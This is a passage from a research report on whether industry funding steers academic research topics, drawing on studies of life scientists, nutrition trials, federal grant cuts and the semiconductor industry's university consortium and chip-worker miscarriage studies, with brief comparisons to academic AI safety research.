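Later surveys also found secrecy among researchers without company grants. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* describes a survey by Blumenthal and others of more than 1,800 life scientists, in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists reported withholding data. Those who withheld data were more likely to have industry relationships beyond research funding. This again suggests that a researcher's other commercial ties matter, as well as who funds the research.

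Members of the same team, led by Darren Zinner, repeated the faculty survey in late 2006 and early 2007. According to Brandeis University's *Heller's Darren Zinner*, almost 2,100 of more than 2,900 eligible faculty members replied, a response rate of 74%. The share with industry research funding had fallen from 28% in 1995 to 20%. Industry-funded scientists were still more likely to report trade secrets and long delays, but patenting and trade secrecy had more than doubled since 1985 among researchers without corporate sponsorship.

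That last finding complicates every comparison between funded and unfunded researchers. If sponsored scientists pass commercial habits on to their colleagues, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect of sponsorship shrinks, even though its effect on the whole field has grown. These habits could plausibly have other causes too. Campbell and colleagues name two US laws passed in 1980 as major stimuli for ties between universities and industry, and those laws also affected researchers without company grants.

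Some interviewees in *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* said that industry ties had delayed their papers or affected what went into them. One said that partners typically had 30 to 60 days to check a paper but could use delaying tactics. Others valued access to data and biological materials that they could not have obtained elsewhere. An AI safety researcher who needs access to a company's model faces a similar trade-off.

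### Students with industry support

Sponsors and supervisors can set a student's topic more easily than a professor's, because the student often joins a project that already has funding. For *University-industry relationships in the life sciences* (1987), Gluck, Blumenthal and Stoto surveyed 693 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at six universities in 1985. According to Powledge, in *Student-Faculty Ties Examined*, 20% had direct industry support and another 15% worked with industry-supported faculty. Most of the trainees thought the benefits of this money outweighed the risks.

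Even so, Campbell and colleagues report that 34% of respondents with industry-supported advisers felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists. Powledge reports that at least 12% of everyone surveyed did. The two figures are consistent if the 34% applies to all the trainees with direct or indirect support, who made up 35% of the total, since 34% of 35% is about 12%.

Trainees whose projects had industry support also reported fewer publications, an average of 2.62 compared with 3.67 for those without. In the mid-1990s survey, however, faculty with industry funding published more than those without, with 14.6 papers over three years compared with 10.1. This may be because companies seek out productive professors, while the students in those laboratories do the confidential work. The two groups of trainees may also have differed from the start. For example, if companies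 supported more students and fewer postdoctoral researchers, their group would have published less for that reason alone.

These results concern communication and output, so they do not show whether a company chose a student's topic. Who chooses the topic matters because a student's first topic can determine the expertise, contacts and publications they bring to an academic job. A sponsor that funds one studentship and moves the student to a different subject may therefore affect decades of work.

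Behrens and Gray (2001), in *Unintended consequences of cooperative research*, compared graduate students with industry sponsors, government sponsors and no outside sponsor on outcomes that included the "climate for academic freedom". They found little difference between students with industry sponsors and those with government sponsors, which counts against the idea that companies restrict students unusually tightly. This is stronger evidence about company money than the 1985 survey because it separates the effect of a company sponsor from the effect of having any sponsor.

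Students with company sponsors and students with public funding can report similar academic freedom while studying different things. A student who applies to a company-backed robustness project knows the subject in advance and may feel completely free while working on it. A student who wants to study how companies decide to release their models would have no reason to apply, and might work at a publicly funded university instead. The two students could both give the highest possible score for academic freedom, even though the company's money increased the number of theses on robustness.

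Students also encounter secrecy that has no clear link to a sponsor. In 2003, *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* surveyed 1,077 life science doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering. Of the life science trainees, 23% had been refused information, data, materials or programming connected with published research. Only 7.9% said they had refused a request about their own published work. People may remember other scientists' refusals better than their own, or a few well-known laboratories may turn down many requests.

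### A department that could afford to refuse money

Mendoza and Berger (2008), in *Academic Capitalism and Academic Culture*, studied a top-ranked American polymer science department that drew about 30% of its research funding from industry. Its faculty estimated that similar departments received 5% or less. Mendoza and Berger visited the department over an academic year and interviewed ten professors, the vast majority of its faculty, for about an hour each.

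The professors said that they chose what to study based on their own curiosity and expertise, and that sponsors had not directed their research. Some had turned down companies whose projects would have interfered with academic goals. Several also said that companies avoided paying for work close to their next product, because the university might own the resulting patents. If AI companies reason the same way, they have less reason to pay universities for product development than the product claim assumes. Some professors found company grants less restrictive than government grants, particularly those from the Department of Defense.

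When they describe their daily work, they report accommodating companies more than these general statements suggest. When a company proposed a project, one professor would consider whether it fitted a student's thesis, required "a slight deviation" or could be a three-month detour. Some agreed to run measurements for companies that supported a larger programme, and defended this as useful training that took little time. Companies often renewed their grants every six or twelve months, but a doctorate took at least five years, so professors also had to keep other funding ready for their students.

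The department employed a full-time director to find sponsors for its industry centre, which had more than 40 corporate partners. The director asked professors about their interests and then looked for companies that should be supporting that work. This is close to industrial selection, since professors whose interests already match a company's get money for students and equipment. Professors who had spent years in industry said that people with their background tended to think more about practical uses, which might help them attract company funding.

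Professors whom companies select in this way can truthfully tell an interviewer that sponsors did not direct their research. They may also adapt their research to sponsors' interests without noticing. A professor who presents work to the same companies every year hears about their problems, comes to find some of them interesting and later names curiosity as the reason for studying them. That explanation would be honest and might be correct, since good research questions often come from conversations with outsiders.

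Mendoza and Berger interviewed no students, so the evidence that industry money improved students' education comes from professors. They also did not interview former members of the department. Suppose ten professors work on subjects that companies like and ten on subjects they don't, and six of the second ten leave because they cannot pay for students. An interviewer who speaks to the remaining 14 may hear that nobody has changed topic, although the share working on company-friendly subjects has risen from 50% to 71%.

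Interviewers for *The Views of Researchers on the Alcohol Industry's Involvement in Science* sought roughly equal numbers of experienced researchers who had and had not worked with alcohol companies. This approach includes people who refused industry money or were never offered it, but it still misses anyone who left the field early.

Mendoza and Berger warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. They attribute the department's bargaining power to its privileged position, and one professor spoke of having "the luxury of being able to say no". Faculty members said some other institutions bent their missions to please sponsors.

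A survey of medical researchers also links dependence on industry money to pressure from sponsors. Science News' *Industry attempts to influence medical care* reports that Patricia Tereskerz and colleagues at the University of Virginia sent questionnaires to 1,479 medical and nursing school researchers in 2005. Of the 703 who replied, 66% had received industry support, and 9% reported first-hand knowledge of compromised research that threatened patients' well-being. UVA Health's *Study offers key insights about how industry funding compromises integrity* adds that researchers who relied heavily on industry money were the most likely to have experienced questionable pressure from sponsors. More than half of those contacted did not reply, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so the 9% could be too high. This bias does not easily explain why pressure was more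 common among the most dependent researchers.

In the 1996 faculty survey, researchers who got more than two thirds of their support from industry were less productive than those who got a smaller share. An AI safety group's ability to refuse a company's preferred topic may likewise depend more on whether it could pay its students without company money than on whether it takes any.

### What AI researchers say

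*A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 AI academics in six university research networks, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to match industry's interests and reframed their activities to appear closer to what companies wanted. They also worried that companies' influence could stifle promising lines of work.

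A researcher who has studied the reliability of statistical models for ten years can describe the same work as AI safety in the next grant application. This reframing protects the original topic from the funder's preferences, but anyone who later sorts papers by title and abstract may mistake the relabeled work for research on a new subject.

Other participants worried instead that industry might lose interest in their research. They feared that exaggerated claims about AI would create expectations that academics could not meet. These researchers saw company attention as a resource, which fits the shared-priorities claim.

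Universities and public funders encouraged much of the adaptation. Berman and colleagues found that both rewarded applied work and partnerships with industry, so a professor could move towards companies' interests to win a promotion or a government grant. One humanities academic described pragmatically choosing to build a career the institution would recognise and "a research agenda that could get funded". This remark was about institutions and funders in general, and does not show that a company set the agenda. Another said that humanities researchers were rebranding themselves as specialists in AI ethics because a little money had become available in that field.

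These interviews took place between May 2022 and March 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT, and covered AI research broadly. *Studying People to Study AI* is closer to the topic of this report. It surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia, and interviewed 17. The study was about the use of human participants in research, so company influence came up only in passing.

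Most of the interviewees' criticisms were about research that companies produce themselves. Three questioned its rigour or neutrality, including a manager at a non-profit who said that companies have business incentives to make their models look "extremely robust". Two others, one of whom worked in industry, were concerned about companies' influence on research more widely. But interviewees also saw a need for closer collaboration, and *Studying People to Study AI* stresses the value of companies' research talent and their data on how people use AI. One academic wanted companies that do risky research to become "more academic". Another participant suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against work from traditional universities.

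The sample limits what can be concluded from these views. The researchers recruited mainly through one conference, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked at a company. The researchers acknowledge that industry was underrepresented and that the interviewees probably already viewed research with human participants favourably.

Participants said more about funding in general. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of funding at 2.3 as a barrier to studies with human subjects, second only to lack of time at 2.6. One researcher had a fully developed proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not carry it out after losing a major grant. A funder can decide whether an expensive study like this happens without trying to change what researchers want to study.

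Supervisors can have a similar effect even when no sponsor is involved. One doctoral student had an adviser who cared mainly about improving scores on standard tests of AI ability. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A survey that recorded only the thesis title and its funder would not show the adviser's pressure or the student's plan to work around it.

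*Studying People to Study AI* argues that when a grant call lists only technical topics, researchers who study people may conclude that the funder does not value their methods and never apply. Its examples include a government-led fund as well as a company's, so the argument applies to public money too. Surveys of grant holders are poorly suited to detecting this effect because they leave out researchers who did not apply.

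## Topic comparisons and funding shocks outside AI

Surveys rely on researchers to notice what influenced them and to admit it. Comparing the topics of published papers by funder provides a check on their answers. Most such comparisons come from health research, and they usually find that companies fund work close to their commercial interests. Far fewer studies can show whether the money changed what researchers studied.

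### What companies pay health researchers to study

Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney led a review of how companies influence research agendas in fields such as medicine, food, tobacco and mining. According to Medical Xpress' *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), the review covered 36 articles, and 19 of them showed that industry tends to favour products, processes or activities it can commercialise. The other 17 addressed different questions. Seven used internal company documents to trace how companies tried to reshape whole fields, and ten drew on researchers' accounts of their experiences.

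Drug and device makers tend to fund research on products that could earn a lot. Food companies typically fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, because a company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, called it "self-evident" that industries fund research on their own products, but noted that their priorities do not always match those of public health.

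Members of the same Sydney group also traced what individual food companies had paid universities to study. They searched the websites of ten large companies, but only Coca-Cola and Mars' cocoa research centre listed their projects in enough detail. They found 204 papers that matched those projects and sorted them by topic, allowing a paper to count under more than one.

| Funder | Papers | On physical activity | On specific nutrients |
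|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | 180 | 82 (46%) | 22 (12%) |
| Mars | 24 | 1 (4%) | 23 (96%) |

The difference fits what each company sells. Research on nutrients can show that cocoa is healthy, while research on exercise draws attention away from sugary drinks. Another 22 papers across both companies were about how scientists do research. One of these, which Coca-Cola supported, criticised the methods of published reviews on sugary drinks and health.

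The table has no row for independent researchers, though, and an exercise scientist funded by Coca-Cola would probably publish on exercise without the money. Of the 204 papers, 63 disclosed no funding source or relevant tie to the company, so some may have been unconnected to its money.

In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) compared funders across 213 randomised trials of nutrition measures against obesity. Two thirds of the trials with food industry money tested changes to specific nutrients. Of all the trials, 44.2% tested changes to nutrients as part of a lower-calorie diet, while only 0.9%, or about two trials, tested whole dietary patterns, so independent researchers neglected these too.

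The same study reports that 33.1% of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviours, compared with 66.9% of the others. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be a coincidence if they described two separate groups. They may instead be the shares of dietary-behaviour trials funded by industry and by others. In that case, industry-funded trials were less likely than the others to address dietary behaviours only if industry funded more than 33.1% of all the trials.

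Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), in a companion paper with the same main title, found no significant difference in topics between funders. They examined 121 studies that followed people's diets and weight over time, but only about ten disclosed food industry money. Nutrients were the focus of 17.4% of all the studies. If four of the ten industry-funded studies had focused on nutrients, that would be more than twice the overall rate, but chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in twelve. The paper therefore provides little evidence that funders' topics are the same.

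### Why these comparisons cannot separate steering from selection

In a hypothetical group of 100 nutrition researchers, 30 have company money. Twenty of those 30 study nutrients, compared with 30 of the 70 without company money. At least two histories could produce these numbers. In the first, 50 of the researchers already studied nutrients, the company preferred to fund them, and nobody changed topic. In the second, only 43 studied nutrients at the start. The company chose its 30 recipients without considering their topics, and 13 of them happened to study nutrients. Seven other recipients then switched to nutrients to please the company.

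The money redirected seven people in the second history and nobody in the first, but the final counts are identical. Telling the histories apart would require a count taken before the money arrived. The funding can do harm in the first history too, since extra money for the chosen researchers can still shift the field through industrial selection. A company might also commission a trial of its own product that nobody else would have run, which would raise the share of commercial topics without taking anyone away from other work.

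*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of the biomedical research agenda, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether industry skews academic topics. It argues that these studies all miss any influence that spreads to other researchers, because they look only at those with direct ties to companies.

In *Does university-industry collaboration adversely affect university research?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Diana Hicks and Kimberly Hamilton looked for this kind of spread in 2.1 million American papers from 1981 to 1994. They used each paper's journal to judge whether it was basic research, which seeks understanding, or applied research, which seeks a practical use. Papers that university and company researchers wrote together resembled the companies' own papers, and Hicks and Hamilton concluded that industry's agenda dominates such projects. But the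 share of papers from single universities in the most basic category barely changed, from 53% to 51%, while the number of joint papers more than doubled.

The joint papers did well on citations, the usual measure of quality. About 3.3 in every 1,000 were among the year's 1,000 most cited papers, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 from single universities. However, Hicks and Hamilton tracked co-authorship, not funding, so a paper by a professor with a company grant but no company co-author would count as ordinary university research. A field can also change its topics without becoming more applied, as AI safety would if researchers moved from one theoretical question to another.

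### When company money led scientists into unexplored territory

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, found that company money can broaden academic research. According to the university's *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), Evans examined over 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant that geneticists use as a standard model. Companies value this research because findings about the plant's genes can help develop crops.

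Evans mapped which articles shared themes, methods or citations and compared this map with the articles' funding sources. Where many articles cluster, scientists are refining a common theory. An article far from any cluster is more likely to explore something new, such as an untried combination of genes, a new technique or an unexamined biological process. If 40 articles test parts of one theory about how plants sense light, another test of that theory would have dozens of close neighbours on the map. An article on two genes that nobody had studied together, written in the hope of finding a plant that survives drought, would have few.

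This method measures theory indirectly, by an article's connections to earlier work rather than by how well it explains anything. Industry-funded articles departed from the established clusters more often than government-funded articles, which tended to stay close to them. Evans concluded that industry pushes scientists "to know less about more".

AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* summarises an earlier, 2006 version of the research, which also drew on fieldwork and archives. Evans predicted that industry would make academics more exploratory and that government money would make them more inclined to confirm existing ideas. The evidence strongly supported the prediction about industry and gave more modest support to the one about government.

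Evans attributes the pattern to who judges the work. Other scientists decide who gets government grants, so an applicant has little reason to step outside the theories those scientists already accept. A company that wants a useful gene cares much less about the theory behind it. It may be satisfied once a plant survives drought, while an academic would ask why and repeat the experiment. Evans sees the two kinds of funding as complementary, but warns that if government support shrinks too far, science could lose both deep theoretical understanding and the methodical confirmation of results.

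These findings count against the idea that company money always makes academic research narrower or more cautious. Companies could still be favouring what they can sell, since an unexplored gene may be valuable because no competitor has studied it. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a sponsor that pays for many new ways to trick a chatbot but for little work on why any of them succeed. Robustness research would become more varied, while understanding of the models would lag behind. Selection may also explain some of the pattern, since a company looking for an unusual gene would probably approach a scientist who already liked to explore.

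### What happened when federal money disappeared

In 2004, the US government cut a defence agency's budget for university computer science research from $214 million to $123 million, and cited higher corporate funding as one reason. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) begin *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with this example, then study the effects of similar cuts across many fields. They use records of everyone paid from a research grant, including students, at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, and link these people to patents, biomedical publications, and tax and employment records.

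Babina and colleagues looked for sudden cuts in narrow federal programmes, such as one for research on cardiovascular disease. A cut counted only if it met three conditions:

- The programme's money fell by at least 40% in a year.
- It later returned to its earlier level.
- It had not risen or fallen by more than 30% in either of the two years before the cut.

Sixty-one programmes met these conditions, and about 1,300 people depended mainly on them. The comparison group was about 16,700 people who depended mainly on 210 other programmes that never had a cut of more than 40%.

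In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

outcome = β × (1 after a cut, otherwise 0) + lead researcher's usual level + average for the university, department and year + unexplained variation

β is the effect of the cut. Suppose people in the affected programmes published 0.30 papers a year before the cut and 0.27 afterwards, while people elsewhere went from 0.30 to 0.32. The estimated effect is a loss of 0.05 papers a year: the 0.03 drop plus the 0.02 rise the first group would presumably have had without the cut. For publications, the researchers also compared each person with their own earlier record. This addresses much of the selection problem, since a company's preference for certain people cannot explain why the same people's publication rates changed after a cut.

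The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Babina and colleagues found no significant differences between them before the cuts, and no sign that their federal funding had already begun to diverge. Their interviews and case studies suggested that a programme usually lost money because an agency had decided to spend more on another. The effects on patents appeared only among people whose federal grants were at least two years old, who were more likely to need new money soon. Patenting by private companies in related areas did not change, so the cuts probably did not simply coincide with a change in the technology.

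On average, the affected programmes lost about half their money and recovered within three years. Their researchers did not recover as quickly. The researchers' federal funding fell by 28% and their total funding by 14%. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that usually received some, although this estimate only just meets a loose threshold for statistical significance. Across all fields, the estimated rise was 15% and could have been due to chance.

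Private money replaced only part of the loss. The average researcher in the data got about 80% of their funding from the federal government and 13% from private sources. A researcher with that mix and $100,000 a year would lose about $22,000 of federal money, while a 29% rise in private funding would add less than $4,000. "Private" here also includes non-profits, so some of the gain did not come from companies.

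The cuts affected different kinds of output in different ways:

| Outcome | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|
| All publications | Down about 15% |
| Basic publications | Down 26% |
| Applied publications | Down about 3%, which could be chance |
| Publications that patents later cited | Up 29% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company in a given year | Down about 80% |

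The researchers classed a publication as basic if it used few terms related to clinical research. Basic publications fell the most, and the lost publications also tended to be more highly cited and in more prominent journals. The 15% fall in all publications is less certain, because it is not statistically significant under two other ways of calculating the margin of error, while the fall in basic publications is significant under both.

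Patents remained rare even after their number doubled. The share of researchers who were inventors on a patent in a given year rose from about one in 430 before the cuts to about one in 200 afterwards. The additional patents tended to receive fewer citations and to influence a narrower range of later inventions.

### Who owned the results

Over 40% of the company-owned patents that came out of the university research belonged to the company that had funded the work, whereas chance would predict 1.6%. But company-owned patents rose by only about 0.0005 per researcher a year, compared with 0.0039 for all patents, so companies owned roughly one in eight of the additional patents. If 40% of those went to the funder, funders owned only about one in twenty of all the additional patents.

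Babina and colleagues reviewed contracts between universities and companies and found that a sponsor may also get rights over patents that a university owns. Harvard's standard contract gives the company an option to negotiate a licence, which can be exclusive if the company wishes. The University of Maryland's requires the university to tell the sponsor about results within 60 days, after which the sponsor can negotiate for commercial use. University contract officers told the researchers that these templates were a starting point and that companies typically asked for more.

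Under a contract between New York University's medical school and an unnamed company, the company owned all the results and could treat them as confidential. The university had only a limited licence to use them for its own research and teaching, and researchers could not disclose confidential information without the company's explicit approval.

Federal grants generally come without a contract of this kind. Babina and colleagues give the example of Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who developed Google's original search algorithm as doctoral students on a federal grant. They could build a company on it partly because the government claimed no rights to it. Industry sponsors may also end up hiring the researchers they fund. Of the privately funded researchers who later worked for any company that funds university research, 20% joined the company that had funded them.

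### Less money or different money

The cuts left researchers with less money in total and made them slightly more dependent on private funders, and either change could affect their work. A biologist who loses a quarter of a laboratory's budget may abandon a long basic project because it costs too much, and may also turn to a company, which prefers applied work and wants rights to the results. Both changes followed the same cuts, so the data cannot show exactly how much each one affected the research.

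Babina and colleagues compare their results with three explanations. If less money only made researchers less productive, patents should have fallen along with publications, but patents rose. If researchers had only moved from basic to applied work, they should have founded more companies, but they founded fewer. The results best fit the third explanation, that sponsors claimed rights to the research, which would produce more patents but fewer publications and start-ups. Babina and colleagues accept that several of these mechanisms could have operated together.

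The private share of funding rose by only three percentage points, which is a reason to doubt that sponsors explain most of the doubling in patents, unless a minority of researchers became much more dependent on companies. Researchers short of money could also have patented existing work before any company paid them, to earn licence fees or attract a sponsor.

*The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, used the same kind of cuts to estimate the effects of the funding source. It found that a higher federal share led to less patenting, more high-tech start-ups and a better chance of staying in academia, while a higher private share had the opposite effects. But the cuts also reduced researchers' total funding, so these estimates could reflect having less money rather than a change in who provided it.

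A cleaner test would compare two groups of researchers who lost the same federal grants, where companies replaced the full amount for one group and a charity replaced it for the other. Any difference between the groups would then come from the source of the money. The test would also need to record research topics, which *Cutting the Innovation Engine* did not. In its data, a heart researcher who moved from studying how cells work to testing a patentable device would appear to be doing less basic research, although the subject was still heart disease. The publication data also cover only biomedical journals, so they leave out most computer science.

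### The price of changing direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured topic choice more directly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepts proposals on almost any health question, but also sets money aside for calls on specific topics. Myers examined which scientists answered these calls, how similar each call was to their earlier work and how much money was available. If scientists readily change topics for funding, a generous call should attract people from distant fields.

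Myers used an existing algorithm to compare the topics in a call or proposal with those in a scientist's publications. For two documents *a* and *b*, it adds up a score for every topic *j*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = sum over all topics of *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

The weight *w* rises with the number of times a topic appears in the document and is multiplied by √(1/*f*), where *f* is how common the topic is in the whole literature, so rarer topics count for more. A topic that is 100 times rarer than another, but appears just as often in both documents, adds 100 times as much to their similarity score. Two papers therefore count as similar if they are both about the Zika virus, but not if they only mention cells.

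Scientists mostly answered funding calls that were close to what they already did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work best matched a call had an effect on applying roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile. More money attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less than similarity.

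Myers then estimated how much money would compensate a scientist for changing direction, allowing for the extra competitors that generous calls attract. Moving by one standard deviation in the similarity scores required a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

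Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20% chance of winning $250,000 a year expects $50,000 a year. To make a less familiar project equally attractive, a funder would have to raise expected funding to $200,000 a year, for example by offering a 20% chance of $1 million or an 80% chance of $250,000.

The fourfold increase produces only a small change of direction. Myers gives the example of a scientist whose last paper reported a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The closest of three possible next projects is a similar monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and the next closest is a DNA vaccine for an immunodeficiency virus in monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would need the fourfold increase to choose the second project over the first, even though both are vaccine research in the same animal.

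These costs have several likely causes. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and years of specialised training may be of little use in another field. Scientists also prefer some topics to others. NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so the calls may have covered topics that scientists found unattractive. A company that asks for work on a popular topic might not have to pay as much.

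Targeted funding can still be worthwhile because it affects who applies. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants appeared to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. For a funder that wants results on a particular topic, attracting the right people may therefore matter more than changing anyone's mind.

### How far topic choice responds to money

In the health sciences, established researchers appear reluctant to change subject, even for large sums, but they change how they work within a subject more easily. Babina and colleagues found that the same researchers produced less basic research and more patents after losing federal money, and Myers found that it took a lot of money to get researchers to change topic even modestly. The two results are compatible, since a laboratory can drop a basic project and keep its equipment, staff and expertise.

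This makes selection a more likely explanation than steering for most of the topic differences in studies like Fabbri's. A company that wants research on nutrients can fund a nutrient specialist at the usual price, or pay several times as much to try to persuade an expert on whole diets to switch topics. The evidence therefore supports the shared-priorities claim for individual researchers, but not necessarily for whole fields.

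Typical company awards to AI researchers are also small by comparison. Amazon's and Google's are usually no more than a tenth of the extra $1 million a year in Myers' draft. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change direction as health scientists, these awards could persuade few established professors to do so.

AI researchers, however, can probably change topics more cheaply. Many safety papers need only a computer and access to a model, so a researcher who studies how to defend chatbots against hostile prompts can switch to testing whether they conceal their goals without buying a new laboratory. Switching to the study of AI developers is harder because it may require interviews, company documents or legal training. A modest grant could plausibly move researchers between robustness and alignment, but it is much less likely to turn a machine learning professor into an expert on how companies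 decide to release models, or the reverse.

Funding can also change a field by affecting who stays in it. In Babina and colleagues' data, people affected by a funding cut became about 30% less likely to work at a university, relative to the average. If public funding for one topic falls while companies support another, some specialists in the first may leave academia without considering the second.

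Students are the most likely to choose topics in response to funding. Myers measured the distance between a scientist's past publications and a new topic, but a first-year doctoral student usually has no publications and little specialised training to give up. The amount of money needed to move an established scientist to a new topic is therefore weak evidence of how easily a sponsor could influence a student's first choice.

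## Chips, tobacco and car exhaust: industries that paid for university research

Training students was part of American chip companies' university funding from the start. In 1982 their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, created the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), the consortium that distinguishes directed, collaborative and influenced funding. *The Semiconductor Industry*, an article on the industry's links with universities and government, says the consortium was meant to train people for jobs in the industry and to run long-range "pre-competitive" research, which is early enough that rival companies can share it.

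In four cases from three industries, it is fairly clear who paid for the research, who chose the topics, who controlled the results and what the researchers found. The cases are SRC, a set of studies on chip workers' health, the tobacco companies' research council and an institute that studies vehicle exhaust.

### How chip companies came to fund half of an academic field

Most of SRC's money came from its members' fees. In the 1990s about 30 companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, together paid roughly $37 million a year. The government also contributed, including a $2.5 million award from the National Science Foundation (1991). According to the award summary, SRC had committed more than $150 million since 1982 and supported more than half of all "silicon-related generic research" at American universities.

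This took little money by the industry's standards. The $150 million averaged less than $17 million a year over nine years. By 2000 the chip industry was spending $14 billion a year on research and development, according to the US National Academies, more than 800 times that average. An industry can dominate a small academic field with little money, and academic AI safety is also small compared with the budgets of the companies that sponsor it.

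Chip companies set the priorities for the university research they funded. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Sets Out Research Needed to Advance Emerging Technologies* describes the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) as working to "define, fund and manage university research on behalf of its member companies". The association also produced a technology roadmap, with contributors from companies, universities and government, which guided what SRC funded. Such a roadmap turns commercial targets into research topics. For example, if chips will need parts half the current size in six years and no existing light source can print them, light sources become a priority and professors who work on them can get funding.

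Company staff also met the researchers regularly. According to a summary on the grants database Grantome, member companies in SRC's nanoelectronics programme assigned liaisons who worked directly with university researchers, followed their progress and promoted promising ideas inside their own firms. The programme trained its graduate students "to think outside the CMOS box" (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips). Over three decades, SRC prepared thousands of graduate students for jobs at its member companies.

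The nanoelectronics programme is evidence that companies also pay for research that isn't close to their next product. Like the plant geneticists in Evans' study, its researchers had industry money to explore unfamiliar topics. SRC also shared results with all its members, so no single company could use SRC to gain exclusive knowledge.

The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Semiconductor Research Corporation* credits the consortium with building "the world's largest and most successful university research force". That is the language of an award citation, and it is hard to say how much the research helped the industry. American chip makers recovered strongly in the 1990s, but the National Academies quote an earlier analysis that attributed the recovery to a complex set of causes, including the business cycle.

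It is also hard to say what research SRC displaced. SRC supported more than half of the field, but many of its professors would have studied silicon anyway, so it redirected a smaller share. The clearest omissions were studies of how chip making affected the workers or their neighbours, which had nothing to do with either of the consortium's two aims. An engineering professor could find a sponsor for a better way to etch silicon much more easily than for a study of what the etching chemicals did to the people using them.

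The industry has since tried to extend its priorities to public research money. In *SIA NSTC Recommendations* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association called it essential that a $13 billion federal research programme be "driven by the priorities of the U.S. semiconductor industry". This would give the industry influence over more research funding than any consortium of its members could afford to provide.

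### Miscarriages among chip workers

Research on the health of chip workers began with James Stewart, a graduate student who also worked as a health and safety officer at the computer company Digital Equipment (Simpson, 2017, *American Chipmakers Had a Toxic Problem. Then They Outsourced It*). In 1984, Stewart told Harris Pastides, an epidemiologist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, about a number of miscarriages at the company's chip plant. Digital Equipment agreed to pay for a study, which Pastides designed and ran.

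Pastides found that women at the plant had miscarriages at twice the expected rate. The company told its employees and the trade association, then made the result public. But the study covered only 34 pregnancies among women in the main production jobs. Twelve of those pregnancies (35.3%) ended in miscarriage, compared with 17.8% among other workers, so six fewer miscarriages would have removed the difference.

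The Semiconductor Industry Association then paid for a much larger study, led by Marc Schenker of the University of California, Davis. UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips* reports that the study cost $3.8 million and took three years, and that the university team designed and conducted it independently.

The association also set up a Scientific Advisory Panel of academics from several disciplines. *Reproductive and Other Health Effects of Semiconductor Work* (Schenker, 1995) reports that the panel helped select the winning proposal, reviewed the work as it went along, examined how the researchers interpreted and reported their results, and explained to the companies what an adequate study would require. Schenker recommended the panel as a model for other industries, but he headed the study it had helped select, so he was not a neutral judge of the panel.

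*Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) reports the main results. In one part of the study, researchers interviewed 904 women at 14 companies about past pregnancies and checked reported miscarriages against medical records. In the other, they followed about 400 women who might become pregnant and tested their urine every day, which also detected losses too early for the women to notice. Both parts compared women who worked in chip fabrication rooms with women elsewhere in the same companies.

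IBM ran a parallel study of its own employees with Johns Hopkins University, which used the same two approaches:

| Study | Miscarriage risk in fabrication rooms relative to other work | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, past pregnancies | 1.43 | 0.95 to 2.09 |
| Davis, women followed over time | 1.25 | 0.63 to 1.76 |
| IBM, past pregnancies | 1.40 | 0.90 to 1.90 |
| IBM, women followed over time | 1.30 | 0.90 to 2.00 |

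These figures adjust for other differences between the groups, such as age and smoking. A ratio of 1 would mean that fabrication work made no difference. Each interval includes 1, so none of the four results by itself could rule out chance. The second Davis result is based on only 53 conceptions.

The results are more convincing when combined. Weighting each by its precision gives a ratio of about 1.36, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. This is only a rough check, because the IBM figures are odds ratios, which tend to be further from 1 than risk ratios.

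The evidence on particular chemicals was stronger. Chip makers coat silicon with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. At the time, its solvents included glycol ethers, which harm embryos in several animal species. In the interviews about past pregnancies, women with any exposure to photoresist chemicals had 1.35 times the miscarriage risk of women outside the fabrication rooms. Women with higher exposure had 2.18 times the risk (confidence interval 1.30 to 3.40). Of the 33 women with the highest exposure to these solvents, ten miscarried.

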